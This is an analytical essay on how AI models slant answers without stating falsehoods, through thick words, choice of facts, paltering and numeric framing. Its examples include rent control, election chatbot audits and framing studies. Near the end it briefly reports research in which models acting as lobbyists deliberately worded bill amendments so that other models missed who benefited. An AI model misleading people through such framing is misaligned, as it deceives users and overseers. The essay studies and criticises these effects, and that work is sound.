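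Attributing a word to someone else can weaken its force without removing it. Cepollaro, with Simone Sulpizio and Claudia Bianchi, asked people to rate how offensive sentences were when they used a slur and when they reported somebody else using it. People rated the reports as less offensive, but still offensive. Slurs are more extreme than thick concepts, so "Critics call the policy cruel" is probably much milder, but the reader has still seen "cruel" next to "policy". The assistant also chooses which critics to quote. When hardly anybody disagrees, attribution can mislead by implying a dispute. "Historians describe the killings at Tiananmen as a massacre" suggests that other informed people describe them differently.

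The last option is to use the thick word, which is best when the facts plainly fit what it describes, when people on both sides of any live political dispute would accept the evaluation, and when a weaker word would mislead. "Massacre" meets these conditions for Tiananmen, although the Chinese government would object, because it mainly disputes whether people should discuss the facts at all. "Cruel" meets them for guards who starve inmates for fun. "Regime" fails the last condition when applied to Stalin's rule, since "government" would mislead nobody in a sentence about millions of deaths. "Terrorist" is harder because people disagree about what the word covers, for example whether an attack on soldiers counts or whether a state can commit terrorism. An assistant can often avoid that argument by applying a thick word to the act instead of the group. "Hamas massacred civilians at a music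 festival" depends on what happened there that day, while "Hamas is a terrorist organisation" also depends on how "terrorist" is defined.

The conditions are stricter for most words about domestic politics, because the evaluation is usually what the two sides disagree about. Supporters and opponents of a tax break for fund managers may agree on how it works but disagree about whether to call it a "loophole". In that case the assistant should describe the tax break, by saying that the managers pay the lower capital gains rate on part of their share of the fund's profits. This is safer than saying "part of what they earn for their work", which a careful supporter or opponent might want to change, because much of the dispute is about whether the money is pay for work or a return on investment.

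## Choosing which facts to mention

An assistant that can describe the fund managers' tax break neutrally still has to decide whether to mention it. An answer about taxes on the wealthy could mention that tax break, millionaires who emigrated, or the cost of collecting a wealth tax. All are relevant, but a readable answer has room for only a few such facts. The assistant has to choose among them using some view of what matters, which is what Weber meant by value relevance. This choice is also harder to check than the choice of words, because a reader can't see which facts the assistant left out.

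### What readers infer from a mention

In lectures at Harvard in 1967, the British philosopher Paul Grice explained how people communicate more than they literally say. He thought people in a conversation assume they are cooperating, and he divided this assumption into maxims. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the conversation needs and no more, and the maxim of relation is to be relevant.

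In one of Grice's examples, a passer-by tells a driver who has run out of petrol that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has mentioned only a location, but the driver will conclude that the garage is probably open and sells petrol, because otherwise it would be an odd thing to mention. In another, a professor writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job, and says only that the student's English is excellent and that he attends regularly. Readers conclude that the student is bad at philosophy, because the professor must know more than this and would have included it if it were good.

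Both inferences affect how people read an assistant's answer. Suppose a user asks how a candidate for mayor did on the school board, and the assistant replies that test scores fell during her term. The user will assume that she had something to do with the fall, since the assistant mentioned it, and that the assistant hasn't left out anything more important, such as a flood that closed the schools for a semester. Either assumption could be wrong even though test scores did fall.

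An assistant that mentions a fall in test scores could add that it doesn't mean to blame the candidate. The disclaimer doesn't contradict the fact, but it leaves the user wondering why the assistant mentioned the scores. Adding a second fact works better, for example that scores fell just as much in neighbouring districts. Mentioning everything doesn't solve the problem, because the maxim of quantity also rules out saying too much. A user who gets forty facts in reply to a simple question will assume that they all matter, or stop reading.

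### The arithmetic of one-sided truth

A small calculation shows how far true statements can shift someone's beliefs. A user wants to know whether a proposed bus lane would shorten the average commute in her city, and she starts with even odds (1 to 1) that it would. Six independent facts bear on the question. Learning any one of the three that favour the bus lane should double her odds, and learning any one of the three that count against it should halve them.

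If she learns all six facts, her odds are 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1, so she is back at 50 percent. If she learns only the three favourable facts and one unfavourable one, her odds are 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × ½ = 4, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80 percent.

| Facts in the answer | Odds that the lane helps | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three for, three against | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Two for, two against | 1 to 1 | 50% |
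| Three for, one against | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Three for, none against | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| One for, three against | 1 to 4 | 20% |

Two assistants could thus leave their users at 80 percent and 20 percent without either stating a falsehood. Each would also have mentioned a fact from the other side, which makes an answer look balanced.

An answer that gives each side the same number of facts can still be badly slanted if the facts aren't equally strong. If three facts each double the odds of a claim and one fact on the other side divides them by eight, the four cancel out, and a user who starts at 50 percent should stay there. An assistant that mentions only one fact from each side moves that user to odds of 2 × ⅛, or 1 to 4, which is 20 percent.

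In practice, facts are rarely independent. For example, two studies may use the same data. Nobody knows exactly how much each fact should change a reader's view, either. The calculation also assumes that the reader takes the answer at face value, which she sometimes shouldn't do.

### When readers know that a speaker selects

The economist Paul Milgrom published the classic analysis of this problem in 1981. He considered a seller who can withhold information about a product but can't lie about it, and asked what a sensible buyer should infer from the seller's silence.

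Suppose everyone selling a used car has a mechanic's report with a grade from 1 to 10, and can show or hide it. The owner of a car with a 10 will show the report. Buyers then know that a hidden report has a 9 at best, so an owner with a 9 will show it too, to avoid being taken for someone with a worse car. The same reasoning applies to an 8, then a 7, and so on, until only an owner with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing the report. Buyers who assume the worst about hidden reports end up knowing the quality of every car. For this to work, they have to know that the report exists and what the seller wants, and showing it has to be free.

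The user who is curious about the bus lane can protect herself with the same reasoning. Suppose she knows there are six facts and picks up a leaflet from a campaigner who knows them all, wants the lane built and has room to print four. The leaflet contains three facts for the lane and one against. The campaigner would have printed a fourth favourable fact if there were one, so the user can work out that the two missing facts count against the lane. That makes three facts on each side, so she should stay at 50 percent.

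If she reads the same four sentences in an answer from an assistant that picked them without regard to side, the two missing facts could point either way, and she would be right to move to 80 percent. The assistant's reputation for neutrality therefore adds 30 percentage points to her estimate. If that reputation is false, and the assistant favours bus lanes as much as the campaigner does, the same true sentences mislead her more than the leaflet would. This is the reason for Weber's complaint about professors who let the facts speak for themselves.

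People make too little allowance for what a speaker leaves out, even when the speaker's motives are obvious. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested Milgrom's prediction in the laboratory. One player saw a secret number, chose whether to reveal it, and gained if the other player guessed high. Players often hid low numbers, and the guessers weren't suspicious enough of silence. An assistant's user is in a weaker position than the guessers, because they knew that a number existed, while she usually has no idea how many relevant facts there are.

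### One study, two answers

San Francisco's rent control law shows how easily this happens with real evidence. In November 1994, voters narrowly decided to extend rent control to pre-1980 buildings with four or fewer apartments. Similar buildings from the 1980s stayed exempt. *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality* (Diamond, McQuade and Qian, 2019) uses this cutoff to compare people who were living in the two kinds of building when the law changed.

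From 2000 to 2004, about 18 percent of the tenants without rent control still lived at their old address. Tenants with rent control were 3.5 percentage points (about 19 percent) more likely to still live at theirs, and 4.5 points more likely to live anywhere in San Francisco. But owners of the newly controlled buildings were 8 points more likely to convert them to condominiums or a similar form of ownership, and the number of renters living in these buildings eventually fell by about 15 percent compared with exempt buildings.

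In the 2019 paper, the economists say only that the lost rental housing "likely" drove up rents. The often-quoted citywide figure of 5.1 percent comes from the 2018 working paper by Diamond and colleagues. In slides from 2020, they put the benefit to covered tenants and the cost of higher rents to renters at $2.9 billion each.

An assistant could use these findings to tell a user what happened when San Francisco expanded rent control:

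> San Francisco extended rent control to small apartment buildings in 1994. Six to ten years later, covered tenants were about 19 percent more likely than similar tenants without rent control to still live at the same address. They were also more likely to have stayed in the city, and this effect was especially large for Black and Hispanic tenants. Economists estimated the total benefit to covered tenants at $2.9 billion.

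It could also say this:

San Francisco extended rent control to small apartment buildings in 1994. Landlords converted some of them to condominiums and redeveloped others, and the number of renters in the affected buildings fell by about 15 percent compared with similar exempt buildings. Economists estimated that the loss of rental housing raised rents across the city by 5.1 percent and cost renters $2.9 billion.

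Both answers are accurate and contain no value judgments, but a user who reads the first will probably think the law worked, while a user who reads the second will probably think it backfired.

Advocates make similar choices. The Manhattan Institute's *Rent Control Does Not Make Housing More Affordable* cites the 15 percent decline under a heading about how rent control makes apartments harder to find, though it acknowledges that tenants in controlled units often pay less. *Rent Control Works*, a paper on the other side, calls the finding that landlords converted their buildings "unremarkable" and points out that legislators could have closed the loopholes that allowed it. The two sides agree that landlords converted buildings, but one presents this as a cost of rent control and the other as a flaw in how San Francisco wrote its law.

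Both invented answers leave out details that a careful reader would want. The 15 percent applies only to the affected buildings. Small buildings made up 44 percent of the city's rental housing in 1990, and the citywide fall in rental supply was 6 percent, according to the 2020 slides. The 15 percent estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is about half its size, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no change to a fall of nearly 30 percent.

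An assistant could say in one sentence that covered tenants were more likely to stay in their homes and in the city, while landlords took some buildings off the rental market, which probably raised rents for everyone else. That sentence is shorter than either answer, so lack of space is a poor reason for giving either one.

Even the fairer sentence leaves out who gained and who lost. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the economists estimate that 42 percent of the cost of higher rents falls on people who had not yet moved to San Francisco. The residents of 1994 bear the rest, about $1.7 billion, so as a group they come out roughly $1.2 billion ahead at the expense of future residents. Someone who believes a city should look after the people already living there will see this as a point in the law's favour, while someone who counts everyone equally will see a transfer with no overall gain.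 An assistant can report the split without choosing between these views, but it still has to judge that the split is worth mentioning.

The choice of study matters too. UCLA Anderson Review describes research on San Diego apartment buildings that found no significant difference in condominium conversions between buildings covered by California's statewide rent law and a group of exempt buildings. The state law is looser than San Francisco's. It lets rents rise by 5 percent plus inflation, up to 10 percent, while San Francisco allows only 60 percent of inflation. If a user's city is considering a loose cap, the San Diego study may be more relevant than the far better-known San Francisco study.

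### Paltering

Psychologists call it paltering when somebody uses true statements to create a false impression. For example, a buyer might ask a company's owner about next year's sales. The owner expects no growth, but answers truthfully that sales have grown steadily for ten years.

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) reports two pilot studies and six experiments on the practice, mostly about negotiation. It distinguishes paltering from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and from lying by omission, which is passively failing to mention something. The owner in the example goes beyond omission because he makes a true statement in order to mislead. According to *Time*, the experiments had more than 1,750 participants, and over half of the business executives surveyed in one study admitted to paltering.

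Many negotiators preferred paltering, or misleading people with true statements, to outright lying. People who paltered judged it by whether their statements were true, while the people they had misled judged it by the false impression. Rogers said in the Harvard Gazette's *Deceiving with the truth* (2014) that paltering "has the same effect as lying" but lets people feel less deceptive than liars. Negotiators who paltered tended to get better deals than those who told the whole truth, but they were more likely to reach no deal and to damage their reputations if the other side found out.

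Targets considered paltering especially unethical when it came in reply to a direct question. This is a problem for assistants, because nearly everything they say answers one. If a company defends a slanted answer by pointing out that every sentence in it is true, it is using the same defence as a palterer, and its users are likely to judge the answer as targets judge paltering.

These results call for some caution because Harvard concluded that co-author Francesca Gino had committed misconduct in other research, which she denies. The paper is *Living #49* in the Many Co-Authors project, where her co-authors can report who collected the data for each study. A listing there doesn't mean a paper is flawed. The main finding is also easy to believe without the experiments, because most people have experienced it from both sides.

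If a language model doesn't intend to mislead anyone, it isn't paltering in the strict sense, but this makes little difference to the user. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec names only the two traditional kinds of lying, but its rule against withholding important information also covers most paltering. The rule suggests a quick test an assistant can run before sending an answer, which is to check whether one more true sentence would reverse the impression the answer gives. Mentioning the lost rentals would reverse the impression given by the first answer about San Francisco, and mentioning the tenants who stayed would do the same for the second.

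Two of the answers that OpenAI rejects in the same document fail this test. One, about Tiananmen Square, leaves out the killings. The facts it includes, such as those about the square's monuments, are true, but almost no one who asks for the square's story wants to hear about monuments instead of the massacre.

The other is the answer about adopting a dog, which is subtler because it hides nothing terrible and consists largely of factual statements. Those statements would still amount to a recommendation if an editor cut the remark that many people consider adoption the better choice. A user with an allergy, or one who needs a dog of a predictable size, would learn nothing about what a breeder can offer. The user would also infer, by Grice's maxim of relation, that he should be thinking about crowded shelters.

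### Facts that somebody else selected

Many assistants now search the web before they answer, so part of the selection happens before the model starts writing. Whoever publishes the most pages on a narrow topic can largely decide which facts the assistant finds.

In September 2026 *Politico* published an audit of seven chatbots by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard's analysts asked the chatbots about the coming American midterm elections and checked whether the answers cited any of twelve partisan sites that resemble local newspapers, six leaning left and six leaning right. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2 percent of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites, with rates ranging from 29.2 percent for Grok to 70.8 percent for ChatGPT. Only one answer identified a site as partisan. In 7.7 percent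 of answers, a partisan site was the only source the chatbot named in its text.

The left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of answers and the right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more often during the period, so the gap doesn't show that the chatbots prefer the left. NewsGuard also chose prompts that involved the twelve sites, so the overall rate is probably higher than it would be for ordinary election questions. NewsGuard stands to gain from the finding because it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

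Journalists found the same pattern a month later. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports for NPR that ChatGPT was picking up such sites while Google's products avoided promoting them. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, for having the "most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site whose sixteen published stories were all about McCann. Its reports on his plan may well be accurate, but an opponent with an equally good plan and no such site would seem to have less to offer.

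A site run by one right-wing man had similar success. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) reports tests by the *Washington Post* in which ChatGPT cited the man's AI-built voter guide, the Ballot Brief, in 22 percent of its election answers and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75 percent. Claude at first relied on established guides from nonprofit groups but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests.

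Milgrom's reasoning explains why this works so well. A voter who gets a leaflet from a campaign knows who chose the facts and can discount them. When an assistant repeats the same facts in its own calm voice, she no longer knows who chose them. An assistant can restore that information in a few words. Two of the lookalike sites, the Alaska Independent and the Alaska Navigator, covered the Senate race in Alaska, and their names don't show who runs them. An assistant citing the second could write, "According to the Alaska Navigator, which the Republican-aligned group One Nation runs."

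### Criteria for a fair selection

Disclosure helps with other people's choices of which facts to mention, but the assistant still needs a criterion for its own. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec has the assistant give each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. This suits factual questions. Flat-Earth arguments get almost no space, and a finding supported by ten good studies gets more than a finding supported by one.

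Evidence is less helpful in deciding what matters. Even if economists were equally sure that rent control kept tenants in their homes and that it raised rents for others, their certainty would not determine which effect should get more space in the answer. Acceptance could settle the question, but somebody must decide whose acceptance counts. Many economists have warned against rent control for decades, while voters in cities with many renters often approve it. Giving more weight to economists assumes that expertise should guide public debate, while favoring voters assumes that popular views deserve more attention, which disadvantages small minorities and people with new ideas.

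An assistant can also choose facts by the user's own aims. A tenant who asks whether to give up a rent-controlled apartment needs to know about the cap on her rent and the rules on eviction, but not the citywide average. Weber allowed teachers to do much the same. This criterion works well for personal decisions, including the one about the dog, where the assistant can ask whether the user has allergies or small children.

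This criterion rests on the value of individual autonomy, and its weakness is that the answer considers other people only if the user cares about them. A landlord who wants to get around a rent cap would learn how to convert his building and might hear nothing about the tenants. On political questions, the criterion can also lead an assistant to flatter the user. OpenAI tells its models that the factual parts of an answer to an objective question should not change with the user's phrasing, but a user who says she wants to defeat rent control is inviting facts that favor one side. An assistant should probably follow her aim if she asks for help with a speech, and ignore it if she asks what the law did.

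Stray's test of maximum equal approval looks for the answer that the largest equal share of each side would call fair. People only have to agree that it represents their view among others, not that it is the answer they want. With invented numbers for the San Francisco question, the choice might look like this:

| Answer | Supporters of rent control who call it fair | Opponents who call it fair |
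|---|---|---|
| Only the tenants who stayed | 85% | 15% |
| Only the lost rentals and higher rents | 20% | 80% |
| Both | 65% | 65% |

The third answer wins, although each side likes another one better. Surveys are too slow for live conversations, but Stray thinks developers could train a model to predict what each side would say, much as they already train models to predict which answers human raters prefer.

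Opponents of rent control would notice that the first answer leaves out the lost rentals. Stray also expects accurate answers to do better on the test, since people who care about evidence won't approve an answer that ignores theirs. But he suggests that the best possible answer about the war in Gaza might satisfy only 20 percent of each side, because partisans tend to see even careful reporting as hostile. Somebody also has to decide which groups count as sides, and perhaps only three to five are practical. An adversary could try to make a fringe view look more popular than it is, much like filling a website with sixteen stories about one candidate.

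Stray bases his proposal on "the equal dignity of the people who hold" the competing views. He presents this as a moral commitment because he doesn't believe AI systems can be free of values. The commitment is attractive to a company with customers on every side, but it protects only people whom somebody thinks to ask. Both sides might approve an answer that omits a fact embarrassing to both, which is the kind of fact Weber most wanted students to face. Diamond and colleagues point out that the future San Francisco residents who bear 42 percent of the cost of higher rents could not vote in 1994. They could not have answered a survey either. Opponents of rent control have their own reasons to mention these residents' losses, so the test would probably work in this case. When nobody in the argument has such a reason, the assistant has to look for the missing people itself, by asking who a policy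 harms and whether any side speaks for them.

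## Framing the facts that are mentioned

Once an assistant has chosen its facts, it has to decide how to present them. Suppose a government plans to raise its top income tax rate from 37 to 39 percent. A household with $1 million of taxable income, $400,000 of it taxed at the top rate, would pay $8,000 more a year. An assistant could describe the change as two percentage points, a 5.4 percent increase in the rate, $8,000 a year, or 0.8 percent of the household's taxable income. All four descriptions are correct, but $8,000 sounds like much more than 0.8 percent.

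### Equivalence and emphasis

Researchers use "framing" in two senses. In equivalence framing, a speaker chooses between logically equivalent descriptions of a fact, such as "90% survive" and "10% die". In emphasis framing, a speaker uses order, length or wording to make some aspects of a matter more prominent than others.

The American communication scholar Robert Entman gave the best-known definition of the broader kind in 1993. He defined framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, in a way that promotes a particular definition of a problem, explanation of its cause, moral evaluation or remedy. This covers the choice of facts as well as their presentation, so both one-sided answers about rent control in San Francisco would count as frames.

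Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, borrows an example of emphasis framing from the political scientist James Druckman. A speaker can present government help for the poor as a humanitarian act or as public spending. Both descriptions may be true, but neither implies the other, so a voter who likes the programme under one and dislikes it under the other may just be thinking about different facts. Equivalence framing uses descriptions that do imply each other, such as "90% survive" and "10% die". Only this kind of framing holds the information constant, at least logically, so psychologists use it to test whether wording alone can change people's minds. Emphasis framing is more common in research on politics and the media. Kühberger cites a count of 380 papers from 1997 to 2007, of which about 60 percent studied emphasis and about 20 percent equivalence.

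### The disease problem and the beef

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the most famous experiment on equivalence framing. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. One group read the programmes' outcomes described in terms of people saved, and the other in terms of people dying.

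| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | One-third chance of saving all 600, two-thirds chance of saving nobody (28%) |
| Deaths | 400 people will die (22%) | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 die (78%) |

In both versions, 200 people survive under the certain option and the gambles are the same. Yet support for the certain option was 50 percentage points lower when the students read about deaths.

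Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and each further life adds a little less than the one before. In a later version they estimated that a gain of x feels worth about x^0.88. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 200^0.88, or about 106, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth ⅓ × 600^0.88, or about 93, so the certain option looks better. When the same outcomes are described as deaths, 400 certain deaths weigh 400^0.88, or about 195, and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths weighs ⅔ × 600^0.88, or about 186, so the gamble looks less bad. The full theory also gives losses about twice the weight of gains, which applies equally to both options, and adjusts the probabilities, which this calculation ignores.

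Equivalence framing also affects judgments that involve no gamble. Levin and Gaeth, in *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information* (1988), found that consumers rated ground beef higher when it was labeled "75% lean" than when it was labeled "25% fat". Psychologists call this attribute framing because the wording changes how a single attribute is described. The difference shrank when the consumers tasted the meat, so labels seem to matter most to people who have little other information, as is usually the case for somebody asking an assistant about a tax reform.

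### How large the effects are

The disease problem has replicated unusually well, although later effects are smaller than the original. Kühberger reports a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies in which 63 percent of people chose the certain option when they read about gains and 41 percent when they read about losses. This 22-point gap is less than half the one Tversky and Kahneman found. A more recent project varied the numbers, topic and layout, and found an average gap of about 26 points. The Many Labs replication project, which published all its results whether or not they were significant, found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. A survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries found an effect of similar size.

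Results for other kinds of framing are less consistent. In a meta-analysis of 25 studies on food, positive wording improved attitudes by 0.82 standard deviations but intentions by only 0.05. Messages encouraging an action, such as cancer screening, work about equally well whether they stress the benefits of acting or the disadvantages of not acting.

Research on moral judgments may be the closest comparison for political questions. *Valence Framing Effects on Moral Judgments* combines 146 experiments with almost 50,000 participants and finds an average effect of 0.50 standard deviations when different people read different frames. Correcting for journals' preference for striking results lowers the estimate to 0.22. An assistant's choice of frame therefore probably won't turn an opponent of a tax into a supporter, but it could sway some undecided users, and an assistant with millions of users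 has many of them.

### What a frame reveals

Tversky and Kahneman thought that equivalent descriptions of the same options should lead rational people to the same choice. By this standard, people make a mistake if they prefer beef described as 75 percent lean to the same beef described as 25 percent fat. Craig McKenzie, Jonathan Nelson and Shlomi Sher disagree, arguing that listeners often respond sensibly to the speaker's choice of frame.

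Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call this leakage. The argument goes as follows:

1. A speaker who describes something usually has a reference point in mind, such as how it was before or what is normal for things of its kind.
2. She tends to mention whichever quantity is high compared with that reference point. If a glass was empty and now has water up to the middle, she will tend to call it half full. If it was full, she will tend to call it half empty.
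3. Listeners have picked up this habit from a lifetime of conversation, so they can infer the reference point from the frame.
4. The reference point is often relevant to what the listener has to decide.

McKenzie and Nelson tested the example of the glass in 2003. People were more likely to describe a glass as "half full" if it had started out empty, and people who read only the description could guess how the glass had started.

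Sher and McKenzie conclude that two logically equivalent frames are information equivalent only if a listener can't infer anything relevant to her choice from the speaker's use of one instead of the other. "75% lean" and "25% fat" are not information equivalent if shops tend to say "lean" about beef that is leaner than average.

Whether a description mentions a success rate or a failure rate can be strong evidence about the thing described. The encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* gives the example of research teams, which get more money when a description mentions their success rate instead of their failure rate. To use invented numbers, suppose people mention the success rate for 80 percent of the teams that do better than their peers and 40 percent of those that do worse, and mention the failure rate for the rest. A manager who starts with even odds and hears that a team "succeeded in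 60 percent of its projects" should move to odds of 80 to 40, which is a 67 percent chance that the team is better than its peers. If she hears that it "failed in 40 percent of its projects", the odds should be 20 to 60, a 25 percent chance. A careful manager would therefore judge the team differently depending on the description, even though both give the same success rate.

This account works best for attribute framing. In their entry, Sher and McKenzie leave open whether it also explains the disease problem. The certain option in that problem has a simpler flaw, because "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400 and a reader might take it to mean at least 200. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea much more widely in *The Psychology of Framing*. They review research on metaphors, grammar and labels as well as numbers, and conclude that every message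 has a frame and that people's reactions to frames are mostly sensible responses to different information.

If this is right, a speaker can communicate an evaluation without stating it. "One in five students at this school drops out" suggests that the speaker expected fewer. "Four in five students graduate" suggests that the speaker is satisfied, or at least relieved. A fact-checker would pass both sentences, and a search for value words would flag neither.

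An assistant can also send such a signal by accident. It might write "one in five drops out" because newspaper articles about schools usually put it that way, even if this school has the lowest dropout rate in the state. The user will still infer that the rate is bad, since she assumes the wording was chosen for a reason. In laboratory games where speaker and listener compete, listeners stop drawing such inferences, but a user has no reason to be that wary of an assistant that presents itself as neutral.

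An assistant can partly avoid this problem by following convention. Almost everybody reports unemployment of 4 percent, not employment of 96 percent of the labour force, so an assistant that does the same reveals nothing about its reference point. An unusual frame would reveal more. But the convention itself reflects a value judgment, as governments publish an unemployment rate because they regard unemployment as a problem.

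### Six ways to frame a number

The devices in this table do not require false statements or openly evaluative adjectives. The examples are invented, except for the one about contraceptive pills.

| Device | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Gain or loss | 95 percent of trains ran on time | 5 percent of trains were late |
| Relative or absolute risk | The pill doubles the risk of a blood clot | The pill raises the risk from 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000 |
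| Baseline year | Burglaries are up 12.5 percent since 2015 | Burglaries are down 10 percent since 2020 |
| Comparison | The scheme costs 0.5 percent of the city's budget | The scheme costs as much as 600 teachers |
| Order | Rents fell 4 percent and building fell 10 percent | Building fell 10 percent and rents fell 4 percent |
| Small words | 60 percent of residents voted | Only 60 percent of residents voted |

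Gain and loss wording affects experts too. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) gave patients, physicians and students figures on two treatments for lung cancer, surgery and radiation. All three groups found surgery more attractive when the figures gave the chance of living than when they gave the chance of dying.

Readers can't work out an absolute risk from a relative risk alone. "Doubles the risk" can describe a rise from 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000 or from 1 in 4 to 1 in 2. In October 1995 the British authorities warned doctors that newer contraceptive pills roughly doubled the risk of a blood clot, and the news caused a panic. Many women stopped taking the pill, even though pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than the pill did. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues cite an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year.

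The burglary figures come from a town with 400 burglaries in 2015, 500 in 2020 and 450 in 2025. A politician in office since 2020 would use that year as the baseline, and her opponent would use 2015. The assistant can give all three numbers in a sentence no longer than either of theirs. Framing through comparisons is harder to fix because the assistant can't list every possible comparison. A sum that sounds trivial as half a percent of a budget sounds like a sacrifice when described as the cost of 600 teachers, although nobody may have proposed to spend the money on teachers.

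*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on order with 278 Americans. Participants judged a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend, and rated each product again after every new piece of information. Some saw an AI summary before the customer reviews and others saw it afterwards. Whichever source came first anchored their judgment. The summaries had more influence when they came first, whereas the reviews had about as much influence in either position. Participants consistently called the reviews more helpful, and often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. The experiment varied the order of two sources, so it is only indirect evidence about the order of facts within a paragraph, where the last position can have its own advantage, especially after a "but".

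The briefest way to frame a number is to add "only" or "just". The number stays the same, but the word implies that it is lower than the reader should have expected. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gives the example of a maximum of $8,900 that becomes "just $8,900". An assistant should be able to delete such words almost everywhere. For example, it can say that turnout was 60 percent and is usually 75 percent, and the reader will know that 60 percent is low.

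### Frames that language models add

Summaries are useful for studying a model's own framing because researchers can compare them with the original text. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had models from five families summarise product reviews and news interviews. Another model then classified each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The two were classified differently in 26 percent of cases. In 10 percent, the summary gave noticeably more weight to the beginning of the original.

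The changes go in more than one direction. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that GPT-3.5-turbo changed 11.2 percent of the interviews from negative to neutral and 8.6 percent from neutral to negative. With the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. Not every change is a distortion. In one example, a customer praises a tablet at length, then complains about its storage and returns it. The classifier labeled the review neutral and the summary negative, but a shopper might think the summary conveyed the main point.

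To test whether such changes affect readers, the researchers showed 70 people either original reviews or summaries. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for readers of the originals. The university and the paper both describe this result as "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, or 62 percent in relative terms. The researchers had picked examples with extreme changes of framing, so the typical effect must be smaller. The models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

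Sentiment is a rough measure, because two summaries can be equally gloomy and still interpret events differently. To look for interpretation directly, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, collected 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems. Three language models voted on whether each summary presented the story through an identifiable lens. An expert in framing checked 320 of the labels, and the researchers used her judgments to correct the estimated rates of framing. In one example, a human-written summary reports a study's finding that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A system's summary of the same article opens by describing a country "hit by a growing scandal".

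About 53 percent of the human summaries on politics also contained a frame, as did 31 percent of those on health and science. The larger models, such as GPT-4 and early versions of Claude, often exceeded these rates, and nearly all of them did on politics. Systems trained specifically on BBC summaries produced less framing than the same systems without that training, which suggests that developers can reduce framing if they have good examples to train on.

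The best evidence on the other side comes from newer products. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) examined the summaries that Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet produce when a reader clicks a button. They used 13,777 articles from 15 American outlets and had a language model rate the slant of each article and its three summaries. About 28 percent of left-leaning articles and 33 percent of right-leaning ones received a less slanted summary, and 95 percent of neutral articles received a neutral one. Averaged over the browsers, the summary was less slanted than the article in about 1,650 cases and more slanted in about 440. Over half of the angry articles received a calmer summary.

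However, the browsers treated the two parties unevenly. They toned down 41 percent of articles favourable to Republicans but only 23 percent of those hostile to them, compared with 35 and 33 percent for Democrats. Edge had the largest imbalance. Xia and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how the original articles express their stance. For instance, praise expressed through adjectives is easier to cut than criticism expressed through reported facts. That would make the imbalance unintentional, but readers still get a less favourable picture of Republicans.

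These results are more compatible than they seem. Xia and colleagues started with many partisan articles and measured left-right slant. Pastorino and Moosavi started with BBC coverage and counted any interpretation, which would include a phrase like "a growing scandal" even though it favours neither party. A model that rewrites everything in the same moderately lively news style could make partisan articles milder and plain ones more dramatic.

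Models can also pass on a frame from their sources. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) includes an audit of 63,926 Chinese headlines and an experiment on models from four developers. In the experiment, a headline's framing affected how misleading and how serious the models judged the news to be. An assistant that searches the web may therefore adopt an outlet's view of what is alarming along with its facts.

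As far as anybody knows, all of this framing is unintended, but models can also frame facts on purpose. In *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents*, Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues (2024) found that models playing corporate lobbyists could word amendments to bills so innocently that other models failed to identify which company would benefit.

### Repairs

Adjusting a model's tone is a poor remedy for biased framing. Alessa and colleagues tried 18 methods, and none worked in every case. One made negative words less likely. When a Llama model used it to summarise reviews, the share of summaries that changed the review's sentiment fell from 14.5 to 13.6 percent, but the share that leaned towards the beginning of the review rose from 7 to 18 percent. A rule against negative words also wouldn't make an answer about a famine neutral. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested AI rewrites of partisan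 news on human readers. Readers from the other side became more receptive only when the rewrite dealt with the ideological framing, and softer language alone didn't help. The models also overestimated how well their rewrites would work, so a developer can't rely on a model's judgment of whether an answer sounds fair.

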